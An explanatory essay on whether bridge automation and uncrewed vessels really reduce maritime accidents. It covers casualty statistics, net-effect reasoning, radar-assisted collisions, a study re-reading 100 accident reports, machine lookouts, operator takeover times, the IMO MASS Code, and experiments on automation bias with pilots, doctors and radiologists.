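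Bratić et al., in *Review of Autonomous and Remotely Controlled Ships in Maritime Sector*, cite an earlier EMSA overview as attributing 71% of accidents to shipboard operations, and presume that less human action on board should mean fewer accidents. The corresponding figure in the 2025 edition, 70.0%, is again a share of contributing factors. The larger problem is the assumption that automation would prevent the accidents to which human action contributes. Of EMSA's 26,751 occurrences, 7,649 included an accident to a person, such as a fall or a strained back, and an autopilot would not prevent a fall from a wet ladder. Accidents also have several causes at once, so the shares overlap. If human error contributed to 80% of accidents and bad weather to 60%, removing both could not prevent 140% of them. EMSA itself notes that the percentages of casualties involving each type of event can add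 up to more than 100%.

People prevent accidents as well as cause them. *Common misunderstandings about the human element*, from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, makes this point and lists "automated systems are safer" as a myth. Removing a person from a system also removes part of its error checking.

The quantity that matters is therefore the net effect:

**Net effect = accidents prevented − accidents newly caused − accidents people used to avert but no longer do**

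In an invented example, a fleet has 100 groundings a year, 50 of them caused by plotting errors. A new chart system eliminates those 50, but wrong settings on the system cause 10 new ones. Each year the fleet also meets 400 dangers that the system cannot detect, such as uncharted rocks. Crews noticed 390 of these in time before the change, but they notice fewer afterwards because they look out of the window less.

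| Groundings a year (invented) | Before | After, if crews notice 376 of 400 | After, if crews notice 340 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting errors | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong settings | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Dangers the crew missed | 10 | 24 | 60 |
| Other causes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **100** | **74** | **110** |

In the middle column the net effect is 50 − 10 − 14 = 26 groundings prevented. In the last column it is 50 − 10 − 50, or 10 more groundings than before. The net effect is zero when crews notice 350 of the 400 dangers, or 87.5%, compared with 97.5% before. A drop of ten percentage points in the share of dangers crews notice would therefore cancel the whole benefit, even though the machine does its own job perfectly.

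Suppose investigators wrote a full report on each of the 74 groundings in the middle column. They would find 24 cases in which the crew missed a danger, but they could not tell which 14 of them an old-fashioned crew would have avoided. No report would cover the 376 dangers that crews still noticed or the 50 plotting errors that no longer happened. Casualty reports can describe the second term of the formula and parts of the third, but they can't be used to count the first.

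Reports of near misses could fill some of the gap if people filed them. The IMO distinguishes a casualty, in which harm occurs, from a marine incident, in which something endangered the ship or would have done if nobody had corrected it. EMSA expects incidents to outnumber casualties, but they make up only 15.5% of the total in its data. In Britain, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB 2025 data shows persistent risk of accidents*, they made up 596 of the 880 occurrences involving merchant vessels in 2025, or 68%. The difference must come mostly from who reports what, since British merchant crews are surely not several times better at preventing casualties, and it is large enough to hide any effect of automation in the figures.

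### A third fewer groundings

The case for removal rests on formal safety assessments that governments commissioned before ECDIS became compulsory, not on the 80% figure. These assessments follow IMO guidelines. They list the hazards, estimate the risks, and compare the cost of each possible safety measure with the harm it should prevent.

After a study of navigation on large passenger ships found ECDIS cost-effective, Nordic and British authorities commissioned *Formal Safety Assessment of Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS)* (2006) to see whether the same was true of other ships, with groundings as the main concern. According to *Worldwide and Routespecific Coverage of Electronic Navigational Charts*, ECDIS was cost-effective for every ship type assessed, namely large passenger ships, oil tankers, product tankers, bulk carriers and gas carriers. In May 2007 the Norwegian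 classification society DNV estimated that making ECDIS compulsory would probably cut groundings by a third, according to PortNews' *Push for mandatory electronic charts continues* (2007).

A one-third reduction in groundings is large for one piece of equipment, but it is believable. An officer who continuously sees the ship's position against the charted depths should run aground less often than one who plots it every 15 minutes. ECDIS only helps where good electronic charts exist, but DNV considered this and found that coverage of coastal waters was already very good and improving.

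The one-third reduction was still a forecast, and it depended on how officers would use the equipment. If, for example, half the expected benefit came from the alarms and half from the display, and half of all ships sailed with the alarms silenced, the reduction would shrink from a third to a quarter. That would still be well worth having. The UK government's impact assessment of the rules on ECDIS and bridge watch alarms prudently listed lower insurance premiums only as a "potential" benefit.

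Because the rule took effect in stages, a researcher could test the forecast by comparing groundings before and after each deadline, using ships the rule never covered to account for other changes in those years. No published study appears to have done this for the world fleet.

The numbers needed are large but not impossible. Suppose one ship in 100 runs aground each year:

- 2,000 ships over five years: about 100 groundings before, 67 after
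- 300 ships over five years: about 15 groundings before, 10 after

Chance makes accident counts vary by roughly the square root of the count. The larger fleet's drop of 33 is about two and a half times the typical chance variation, but the smaller fleet's drop of five could easily be due to chance. A single country's accident reports would rarely be enough to detect an effect. Early buyers would also bias the comparison, because owners who fitted ECDIS years before the deadline were probably already more careful than average.

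### Radar and speed in fog

A forecast like DNV's also depends on the assumption that ships will sail the same way with the new equipment as they did without it. Radar is the standard example of this assumption failing.

Shipowners fitted radar to merchant ships in large numbers after the Second World War, and it seemed likely to end collisions in fog. But ships with working radar collided often enough during the 1950s that seafarers and lawyers spoke of "radar-assisted collisions". The best-known collision happened on 25 July 1956, south of Nantucket, not far from where the *Royal Majesty* would run aground 39 years later. The Italian liner *Andrea Doria* was doing nearly 22 knots in fog, only a little below its full speed, and the Swedish liner *Stockholm* was approaching at about 18 knots. The officers on each ship had seen the other ship on radar from miles away, but they came to opposite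 conclusions about which side they would pass on. They turned into each other's path, and 51 people died in the collision.

The collision rules of the time already required a "moderate speed" in fog, and a common interpretation was that a ship should be able to stop within half the distance its officers could see. Masters with radar felt that they could see for miles. The arithmetic shows what they were trading. Suppose that visibility is half a mile and two ships are meeting head on:

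| | Closing speed | Warning by radar at 12 miles | Warning by eye at half a mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 6 knots, no radar | 12 knots | None | 2½ minutes |
| At 22 and 18 knots, with radar | 40 knots | 18 minutes | 45 seconds |

Compared with an officer on a slow ship without radar, an officer who reads the radar correctly has far more time to react, but one who misreads it has less than a third as much. The master has given up a modest but dependable margin for a larger one that depends on the officer reading the radar correctly.

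Owners benefited from radar because liners that kept their speed in fog arrived on time. Economists call it risk compensation when people trade part of a safety improvement for another benefit, in this case speed. Accident counts reflect only the safety improvement that remains. Rule-makers responded by adding guidance on radar in 1960, and the present rules, agreed in 1972, require a "safe speed" and warn officers against assumptions based on scanty radar information.

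The phrase "radar-assisted collision" has the same weakness as other casualty evidence, because it covers the ships that collided but not those that passed safely because somebody saw an echo in time. Even in the 1950s, radar may well have prevented more collisions than it assisted. But the decade's collisions do show that estimates of a safety device's benefit are too high if they leave out what its users will do with the extra margin. With ECDIS, crews can be similarly tempted to pass closer to reefs.

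### Fewer ships lost

The strongest evidence that automation removes human error is that shipping became much safer while bridges were being automated. The caption to The Maritime Executive's *2025 Claims Data Shows That Shipping Has Come a Long Way* puts 2016 losses at about one ship every three days, or some 120 a year. MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026), summarising the insurer Allianz's annual review, gives 43 total losses for 2025, or one every eight and a half days. If the two counts are comparable, losses fell by almost two-thirds in nine years. Reported incidents fell too, from 3,353 in 2024 to 2,818 in 2025.

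European figures also show a decline in the worst accidents. EMSA recorded 106 very serious casualties in 2018 and 51 in 2024, and deaths fell from 106 in 2015 to 37 in 2024. In a narrower count by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 22 people died in accidents involving EU-registered ships in 2025, seven more than the year before (The Brussels Times, *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally*, 2026). That was still below the five-year average of 27, and with numbers this small, one bad accident can reverse a trend.

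DNV's figures relate more directly to the tasks that bridge automation performs. Casualties from collisions, groundings and sinkings were 26% lower in 2024 than in 2014, according to a summary posted by Sea and Job.

By contrast, EMSA's overall accident rate has hardly moved. It averaged 131 casualties and incidents per 1,000 EU-flagged ships a year from 2015 to 2024, and was also 131 in 2024. This period includes the last stages of the ECDIS rule. Accidents may have become milder without becoming rarer, or crews may now report small events that they previously did not. The rate also includes falls, burns and engine breakdowns, so it is a poor measure of changes on the bridge.

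The types of ships lost and the causes of incidents make it harder to credit bridge equipment with the fall in losses. Fishing vessels made up 59.9% of the ships in EMSA's loss figures, and the ECDIS rule does not apply to them. Machinery damage, which better charts do not prevent, accounted for 53% of the incidents in Allianz's figures for 2025.

MarineLink credits the decline in incidents to ship design, regulation, safety management and working practices, which also changed during those years. Newer ships have stronger hulls and better engines as well as the newest bridge equipment, so simply comparing automated ships with less automated ones largely means comparing new ships with old ones. Port inspections also prevent sinkings, whether or not a ship has ECDIS, because inspectors in many ports detain dangerous foreign ships, which pushes the worst operators to repair or scrap them.

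Growing traffic works in the opposite direction. Bogalecka's *Collision and Contact* analysed more than 4,700 accidents from 2004 to 2021 and found that collisions and contacts were the most frequent starting events. As traffic grows, the number of possible encounters rises faster than the number of ships. If 10% more ships use a strait, the number of pairs that could meet grows by 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21), so a steady number of collisions in growing traffic would be an improvement. Bogalecka argues that heavier traffic can also tire and distract crews.

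The pandemic shows roughly how much these background changes matter. Traffic around Europe fell in 2020, and EMSA's rate dropped 17%, from 139 per 1,000 ships in 2019 to 115, with no change in automation to explain it. War can inflate the totals. In DNV's data, war-related casualties rose from 12 in 2023 to 51 in 2024.

Bridge automation has probably done more good than harm, because losses would probably not have fallen so far if every error it removed had moved elsewhere. The drop in collisions, groundings and sinkings supports this better than the drop in total losses does. Automation's share of the 26% drop is unknown. It could account for most of the drop or only a few points, and if port inspection and newer ships would have produced a larger drop on their own, automation could have done net harm.

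### A hundred accidents without a crew

Some researchers have tried to assess the net effect from casualty reports by asking what would have happened if nobody had been on board. In the best-known attempt, *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) re-read 100 accident reports covering 119 vessels, nearly all from 1999 to 2015. The accidents killed 63 people. The sample includes the *Ovit* and the *Lysblink Seaways*.

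They imagined each ship as uncrewed and sailing itself, with an operator ashore ready to take over when the system sent an alert. For each report, they then assessed whether the accident would have been more or less likely and, if it had still happened, whether the consequences would have been worse or milder.

To judge whether accidents would be more or less likely without a crew, the study sorted the causes in each report into 21 categories and assessed each category. Hardware faults would be more likely to lead to an accident, since nobody on board could repair anything. Bad planning would be less likely to, because the ship's software and several people ashore could all check the plan. When an accident had causes of both kinds, the study went by the direct cause. It then rated the consequences as worse without a crew if, for example, people had needed to enter an enclosed space, rearrange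 pipes by hand or rescue survivors from another ship. It rated them as milder mainly when crew members had died or been seriously injured.

The fire on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in July 2010 illustrates the method. It broke out three hours after the ship left Port Klang in Malaysia, probably in a chemical that had overheated in the sun. The crew had stowed the chemical legally, so Wróbel and colleagues judged that an uncrewed ship would have been equally likely to catch fire. The crew brought the fire under control in about 24 hours, with help from other ships and an aircraft. They rigged hoses by hand and opened containers to put out smaller fires inside. The researchers concluded that the damage would have been greater without a crew.

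| Type of accident | Cases | Less likely uncrewed | More likely uncrewed | Milder uncrewed | Worse uncrewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 16 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **47** | **16** | **12** | **51** |

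The remaining cases in each row would have been much the same either way. The figures for worse outcomes in stability and cargo follow from the study's other counts and descriptions.

In the table, removing the crew helps mainly with groundings and collisions. Of the 52 groundings and collisions, 40 would have been less likely without a crew and four more likely. Of the other 48 accidents, seven would have been less likely and 12 more likely. Groundings and collisions made up a smaller share of this sample (52%) than of accidents worldwide (73%, according to the study). Reweighting the results to match the worldwide share gives about 60% less likely and 12% more likely, compared with 47% and 16% in the sample. This correction is rough because the sample leaves out accidents during berthing and in narrow channels, where a crew might be aboard anyway.

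These results favour removal for the tasks that bridge automation takes over, but they follow partly from the study's assumptions. Wróbel and colleagues supposed that the control system would handle most conditions properly and detect unexpected ones "in ample time", an assumption they call somewhat idealistic. A ship with such a system would avoid most groundings on sandbanks. They also counted bad planning as less likely on an uncrewed ship because more parties would check the plan. On the *Muros* and the *Ovit*, software did check the plan and list the danger, but nobody acted on the list. To prevent this, the system would need to refuse the route.

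"Less likely" also does not specify an amount. It might mean half as likely or 1% less likely, so subtracting 16 from 47 does not give the number of accidents prevented. The researchers rated only about 30% of their judgements as low in uncertainty and 10% as high. They also wrote that when a shore operator is called in, the possibility of human error is "not eliminated, but rather transferred to a control ...".

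The study's most important limitation for judging the net effect is that all hundred of its cases were accidents, so the sample leaves out those that crews prevented. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess how often crews avert accidents, because data on those events are not public. In the invented fleet above, they would have seen the 100 groundings but not the 390 dangers that crews noticed. To include those, observers would have to join ordinary voyages and record each time an officer put something right, much as MAIB and DMAIB investigators rode along to watch officers use ECDIS.

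Later writers have sometimes overlooked these limits. Bratić et al. cite the 2017 study to support their presumption that less human action means fewer accidents, although half of its cases would have ended worse. *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels Design*, which Wróbel, Krata and Montewka wrote before two of them worked on the 2017 study, criticises an earlier safety assessment for ignoring what would happen after an accident with nobody aboard to limit the damage.

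In ten of the hundred cases, it was judged that the accident would have been more likely, and its results worse, if the ship had been uncrewed. Nine were fires or mechanical breakdowns. The tenth was a collision in which one crew had to abandon ship, and an uncrewed vessel might have had no way to take them aboard.

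## Ships with no crew on board and machine lookouts

The uncrewed ships in the re-analysis of 100 accident reports were hypothetical, but real uncrewed vessels now work at sea every day. Most are small craft that survey the seabed or serve navies, and cargo ships without crews are still rare. Removing people from the bridge removes the lapses they would make there, but people ashore still write the software, repair the equipment, decide when the vessel sails and watch it on a screen.

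### Where the error can go

A remote operator sits in a control room ashore, called a remote operations centre, and monitors the vessel through cameras and other sensors. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that on long ocean passages one operator will oversee several ships and seldom intervene, and will therefore lose skills and "ship sense". Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who get little practice.

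Designers decide in advance what a vessel will do when something fails, and a choice that suits one emergency may not suit another. In March 2019 the engines of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* shut down automatically in a storm off Norway because their lubricating oil pressure was too low. The oil tanks held less than the engine maker recommended, which was a maintenance error. The shutdown protected the engines, but the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding. The ship's engineers restarted the engines, which nobody on board an uncrewed ship could have done.

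Managers can also make errors when they set or overrule a vessel's operating limits. The Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), a British charity, publishes seafarers' safety reports anonymously. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes* describes a mission that was extended for commercial reasons, although the marine team was worried about worsening weather. The vessel capsized in busy waters on its way home. CHIRP asked whether the decision-makers had accepted a higher risk because nobody was on board. If so, they gave up part of a safety benefit, much as masters with radar did when they kept up their speed in fog.

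The crews of other vessels also take on the new work of noticing a small craft with nobody on deck and guessing what it will do next.

### The *Iceni Legend* and X18

At 12:13 on 19 September 2025 the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X18 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, 25 nautical miles east of Felixstowe. The 22.4-metre *Iceni Legend* was taking personnel to a turbine, with six people aboard. X18, which was 4.58 metres long and weighed 840 kilograms, was carrying out an underwater survey. Nobody was hurt. The *Iceni Legend* returned to port taking on water through its damaged port bow. X18 sank, and nobody has recovered the wreck.

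These facts come from the interim report that MAIB published in September 2026. Its inspectors looked at the conditions on the day, whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, and the rules for autonomous and uncrewed vessels. By then they had finished investigating and were drafting the full report, which MAIB does not appear to have published as of early December 2026. The interim report does not give a cause, the vessels' speeds or an account of what anyone saw.

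Glare may have been a factor. MAIB recorded clear skies and a sun "low in the sky", although at that hour and place in September the sun is nearly 40 degrees above the horizon. The effect of its reflection would depend on the *Iceni Legend*'s heading and the state of the sea. The vessel's speed would also matter, and Riviera (2025) gives its top speed as 32 knots. If it was doing 25 knots and its crew could have spotted such a low craft at half a nautical mile, they had 72 seconds to see it and turn.

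CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel (CTV)* names neither vessel, but its details match this accident. The crew transfer vessel was heading into the sun's reflection, and its crew did not see the uncrewed craft. CHIRP considered the bridge team's loss of situational awareness the primary cause and doubted that the team was watching radar and AIS effectively.

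That may prove right, but CHIRP does not carry out investigations, and almost all of its analysis concerns the people on the crewed boat. The collision rules require both vessels to keep a lookout, but CHIRP did not examine what X18's operator ashore could see or whether X18 could have got out of the way. MAIB's inspectors asked about both vessels' ability to see, so their findings should be a better guide.

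Someone aboard X18 might have seen the *Iceni Legend* coming and moved X18 or radioed the other vessel. But that person would also have been in the water when X18 sank, and two men died when the *Scot Carrier* capsized the *Karin Høj*. Having no crew may therefore have made the X18 collision more likely and its outcome milder, but the public evidence is clear only about the milder outcome.

### Near misses

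CHIRP's *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels* describes another encounter that seafarers reported, between a large ship and two small uncrewed vessels in the North Atlantic. The ship's officers detected both vessels on radar and AIS from 7 miles away, but had trouble seeing them even in mild seas. The second vessel seemed to be drifting and would have passed 0.2 miles off, so the ship turned to port to widen the gap to nearly half a mile. The uncrewed vessel then sped up to about 5 knots and began to cross the ship's bow at close range, and the officers had to turn again at once.

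Nobody has explained publicly why the uncrewed vessel sped up. Its software may have resumed a survey line, or an operator may have sent a command without noticing the ship. CHIRP advises officers in doubt to call such a vessel by radio, since it must have a human master who monitors the radio, wherever they are.

CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes an uncrewed vessel and its support boat that left a fuelling jetty in a harbour as a crowd of yachts came in, and could not manoeuvre safely among them. A crewed workboat might have got stuck in the same way, so this near miss is better evidence about the decision to leave the jetty than about automation.

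The makers of the *Lightfish*, a small uncrewed vessel, told Breaking Defense (2025) about a third encounter, in which a Chinese destroyer shadowed it closely for 20 minutes. As on the *Solong*, the sensors worked. The *Lightfish* was broadcasting its position by AIS and reported that it had detected another vessel, but the company found out about the encounter only afterwards.

IIMS's *CHIRP Annual Digest 2025-2026 published* notes that reports about uncrewed vessels are increasing, in a year when CHIRP received 330 reports of all kinds. More uncrewed vessels are at sea, so more reports would arrive even if each vessel had become safer. Nobody can calculate a rate from these reports without knowing how many hours the vessels spend at sea.

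### How a machine lookout works

A machine lookout uses software to do what an officer does by eye, with radar and with a compass. Each step of this work depends on the one before it. Some systems advise a crew, and others steer an uncrewed vessel.

| Step | What the system does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Cameras, radar and AIS pick up objects around the vessel | Glare blinds a camera, a small hull gives a weak radar echo, or a boat has no AIS |
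| Match | Software decides which image, echo and AIS signal belong to the same object | Two boats become one, or one boat becomes two |
| Classify | A trained model labels the object, for example as a ship or a buoy | The training images contained nothing like it |
| Predict | Software calculates how close the object will pass, and when | The object changes course or speed |
| Respond | The system alerts a person or steers clear | Nobody answers the alert, or the other crew does not expect the turn |

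Cameras matter most for small boats, which often have a weak radar echo and no AIS. *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* (2018) explains why judging their distance is hard. Because the sea is flat, software can estimate the distance from how far below the horizon a boat's waterline appears, but the relationship between pixels and metres is not linear.

Suppose a camera stands 10 metres above the water and each pixel covers 0.0005 radians, or about 0.03 degrees. A boat 500 metres away appears 40 pixels below the horizon, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 13 metres. At 2,000 metres, the boat appears only 10 pixels below the horizon, and the same error changes the estimate by about 220 metres. The ship's rolling makes the measurement harder. Radar measures distance far more accurately, so designers combine the two, but when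 radar misses a boat, the software has only the camera's rough estimate.

Recognising the boat is a separate problem. *NavEYE* (2026) describes a system that combines cameras, radar and AIS, and compares several versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. Models trained only on general pictures did relatively badly on images of ships. The version chosen after further training on ship images was a small one that could process 565 pictures a second. A computer can therefore look at the sea far more often than an officer does, but it recognises only what resembles its training images.

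To predict a collision, the software treats its own vessel as standing still. If r is the other vessel's position relative to its own and v is the other vessel's relative velocity, then:

- Time to the closest point: t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²
- Distance at that point: |r + v × t|

If the distance is below a set limit and the time is short, the system raises an alert or looks for a way to avoid the other vessel. One common method simulates a fixed set of course and speed changes, scores each for collision risk, breaches of the collision rules and effort, and picks the best.

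The formula assumes that neither vessel changes course or speed, and the Atlantic encounter shows what can happen when one does. Suppose the large ship was making 15 knots and was due to pass the drifting craft at 0.45 miles. If the craft starts across the ship's bow at 5 knots when it is 1.35 miles ahead, the predicted passing distance drops to zero, with under five and a half minutes left. The earlier prediction was calculated correctly, but it assumed the craft would keep drifting. Software can recalculate every second, which a busy officer cannot, but recalculating does not reveal what the other vessel will do next.

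Some dangers have little to do with distance. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boat flying a flag that means a diver is down. An officer who knows the flag stays well away, but conventional collision-avoidance software steers round the boat as it would round a buoy and may pass over the divers.

### What the trials have found

Christensen and colleagues tried to fill that gap with a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret pictures and answer in words. Their program, Semantic Lookout, draws several short paths across open water on the camera image, and the model picks the most cautious one or keeps the vessel in position. A human operator can override it at any time with a joystick.

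University researchers, working with a co-author from the chipmaker Nvidia, tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and compared its choices with those of human judges. It matched the judges better than simple rules based only on geometry, such as keeping to starboard, and kept the vessel farther from fires than those rules did. Models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The team also ran the whole sequence once on the water, from alert to human takeover. The results show that the idea can work, but 40 scenes and one live run are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

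The other results come from companies that sell such systems, and Laursen collected several of them. The German manufacturer Anschütz tested its collision-avoidance system in more than 250 scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord, and said that every function had performed excellently. It gave no failure rate. Even if the system made no mistakes at all, a rule of thumb for tests without failures puts the upper limit of the true failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of tests:

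3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%, or about one encounter in 83

A ship in a busy strait can have that many encounters in a few days. The true rate may be much lower, but 250 tests are too few to show that. The tests are also not a random sample of what ships meet, because engineers choose them.

Robosys Automation, another vendor, asked participants in simulators at the Australian Maritime College to distinguish courses set by its software from courses set by people. The company's chief strategy officer said the software's choices fell in the middle, while people's were more extreme. He gave no numbers, and resembling an average navigator doesn't show that the software avoids collisions. Predictable behaviour is still useful, because officers on other ships have to guess what the vessel will do.

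Kalevi Tervo, who develops autonomous ship systems at ABB, told Laursen that an electronic lookout is most useful when little is changing, as on the open sea in good weather, when people get tired and bored. Human lookouts also use their initiative and do things that no procedure lists. This division of work is sensible, but it means that the system would hand over to a person just as the situation became difficult.

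### How long it takes to take over

A person who has been doing something else needs time to understand the situation before they can steer well. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that distracted drivers of automated cars need about 7 seconds. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments showing that operators of inland vessels can take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios.

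On merchant ships, the nearest equivalent is an officer calling the master to the bridge. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. The masters said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in emergencies, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

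| Who takes over | Time needed | Distance covered at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted car driver | About 7 seconds | 43 metres |
| Operator of an automated inland vessel | More than 20 seconds | More than 120 metres |
| Master in an emergency, average | 2.9 minutes | 0.6 nautical mile |
| Master in an emergency, slowest answer | 10 minutes | 2 nautical miles |

In the most stressful calls they remembered, the masters had an average of 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late, and needed 3.1. The average margin was therefore five minutes, but this doesn't show how many calls came too late. The figures also come from memory and a small sample. Remote operators should be quicker than masters because they would not have to climb stairs, but an operator switching from one ship to another would still need time to catch up.

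The masters' opinions of the alarms may be more useful than their timings. Of 37 who described their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover had been effective, but only 18 said the bridge alarms had been. An officer can explain what worries them and what they have already tried, whereas the operator of an uncrewed vessel may get only the alarm. In *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch From an Autonomous Navigation System*, Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz (2021) therefore studied how officers hand over the watch to each other and based their design for the machine's handover on that.

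People who respond quickly to an emergency may not yet understand the situation. In *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency collision avoidance*, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025) hid a simulator's display behind a whiteboard, then suddenly gave students, officers and captains control of a ship in danger of collision. The students and officers who avoided colliding acted quickly to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they first worked out what was going on. Both approaches can succeed, but the captains' approach requires an earlier alert.

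Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in simulated remote control. Performance was worse when:

- they supervised three vessels instead of one
- they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60
- they had no decision-support software

Monitoring for half an hour instead of five minutes made people more bored but had only a small effect on their performance. This is weak evidence against MAIB's view that people make poor monitors. But Mackworth's volunteers did markedly worse only after their first half-hour, and a remote operator's shift lasts much longer. Trained navigators did no better than video gamers, although the intervention tasks were short and covered only part of a navigator's work.

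The result for three vessels matters commercially because much of the saving from remote control depends on one person looking after several ships. According to CHIRP, each remote operator is limited to one vessel, although one master can be responsible for several.

Taking over also requires a working data link. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, assessed remote control of inland ships for the Dutch government and concluded that a total loss of connection was a critical risk. Unless the ship can hold a safe position or track by itself, a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse. Semantic Lookout is meant to provide such a fallback for the seconds or minutes before an operator responds, but the connection could stay down longer.

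### The IMO code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the Code covers remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships and is meant to provide the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. It includes a chapter on software principles, including accountability and controllability.

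The Code makes the master responsible for the ship at all times, even when the master is not on board. A court or an investigator can therefore identify who is responsible, but the master may still be unable to prevent an accident. A master ashore may depend on software that somebody else wrote and on an operator watching the screen. IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session* records that the committee saw no need, at this stage, for separate rules on delegating the master's duties. The committee also left governments free to decide whether the international training standards for seafarers should apply to people in remote operations centres. Britain has begun to define the remote operator's job, and the UK government's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) distinguishes between operational and management levels of responsibility.

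In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the legal scholar Friedman (2026) identifies a contradiction in a late draft of the Code. The draft defined an autonomous ship as one with systems that work without human help, but it also required human oversight and control. She questions whether any function could be completely autonomous under such rules. In practice the requirement probably means that a person must always be able to step in, so the research on takeover times is directly relevant. Yet when Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code, the committee postponed the subject to an "experience-building phase", in which governments will try out the Code.

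The Code would not have applied to X18. It covers cargo ships under Chapter I of the Safety of Life at Sea convention, which excludes those below 500 gross tonnage. The craft in the near misses were also small. National rules govern most of the uncrewed vessels that crews are meeting now.

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee's December 2026 session was due to decide what governments should report during the experience-building phase and in what format.

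## What the casualty record implies for deploying AI

Shipping will have no binding rules for autonomous ships before 2032, but hospitals and software companies already use AI every day, both to advise people and to act for them. The casualty reports suggest several ways this could go wrong. A machine can lose a good input without anybody noticing. People can be unsure who or what is in control, or leave a bad setting in place for years. They stop reading alerts that come too often, and they are poor at watching something that rarely fails. Evidence from AI use in 2025 and 2026 supports some of these concerns better than others.

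### Following the machine's advice

Most of these problems involve automation bias, which includes following a machine's wrong advice and assuming all is well because no alarm sounds, as the third officer of the *CSL Thames* did. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on it in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the set-up.

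Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges never did.

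Aviation Today (2000) reports that students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students with only the instruments missed 3%. The aided students also followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. According to Skitka's report, they still did better overall.

| Events | Number | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
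| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| **Total** | **100** | **83.68** | **88.67** |

The aid prevented about 11 errors on ordinary events and caused about six on faulty ones, a net reduction of about five. On average, it added 0.52 errors per faulty event and prevented 0.13 per ordinary event. At those rates, it would cause as many errors as it prevented if it failed on about one event in five. Judging the aid by this count treats every error as equally serious, which is a poor assumption for a ship, because years of accurate positions do not make up for one grounding.

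The students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, but their distrust did not stop them from following it. A second person may not help much either. In a separate experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced the wrong actions but not the missed events. Shipowners who put a second person on the bridge at night should therefore give that person a separate job, such as looking out of the window, instead of having both people watch the same screen.

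### Doctors with AI advice

Medical researchers have since run similar experiments with modern AI. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on such tools, including how to evaluate their output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If all of it came from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on each.

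NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it measured the harm of bad advice relative to good advice rather than to no advice.

Experience only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but its score still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

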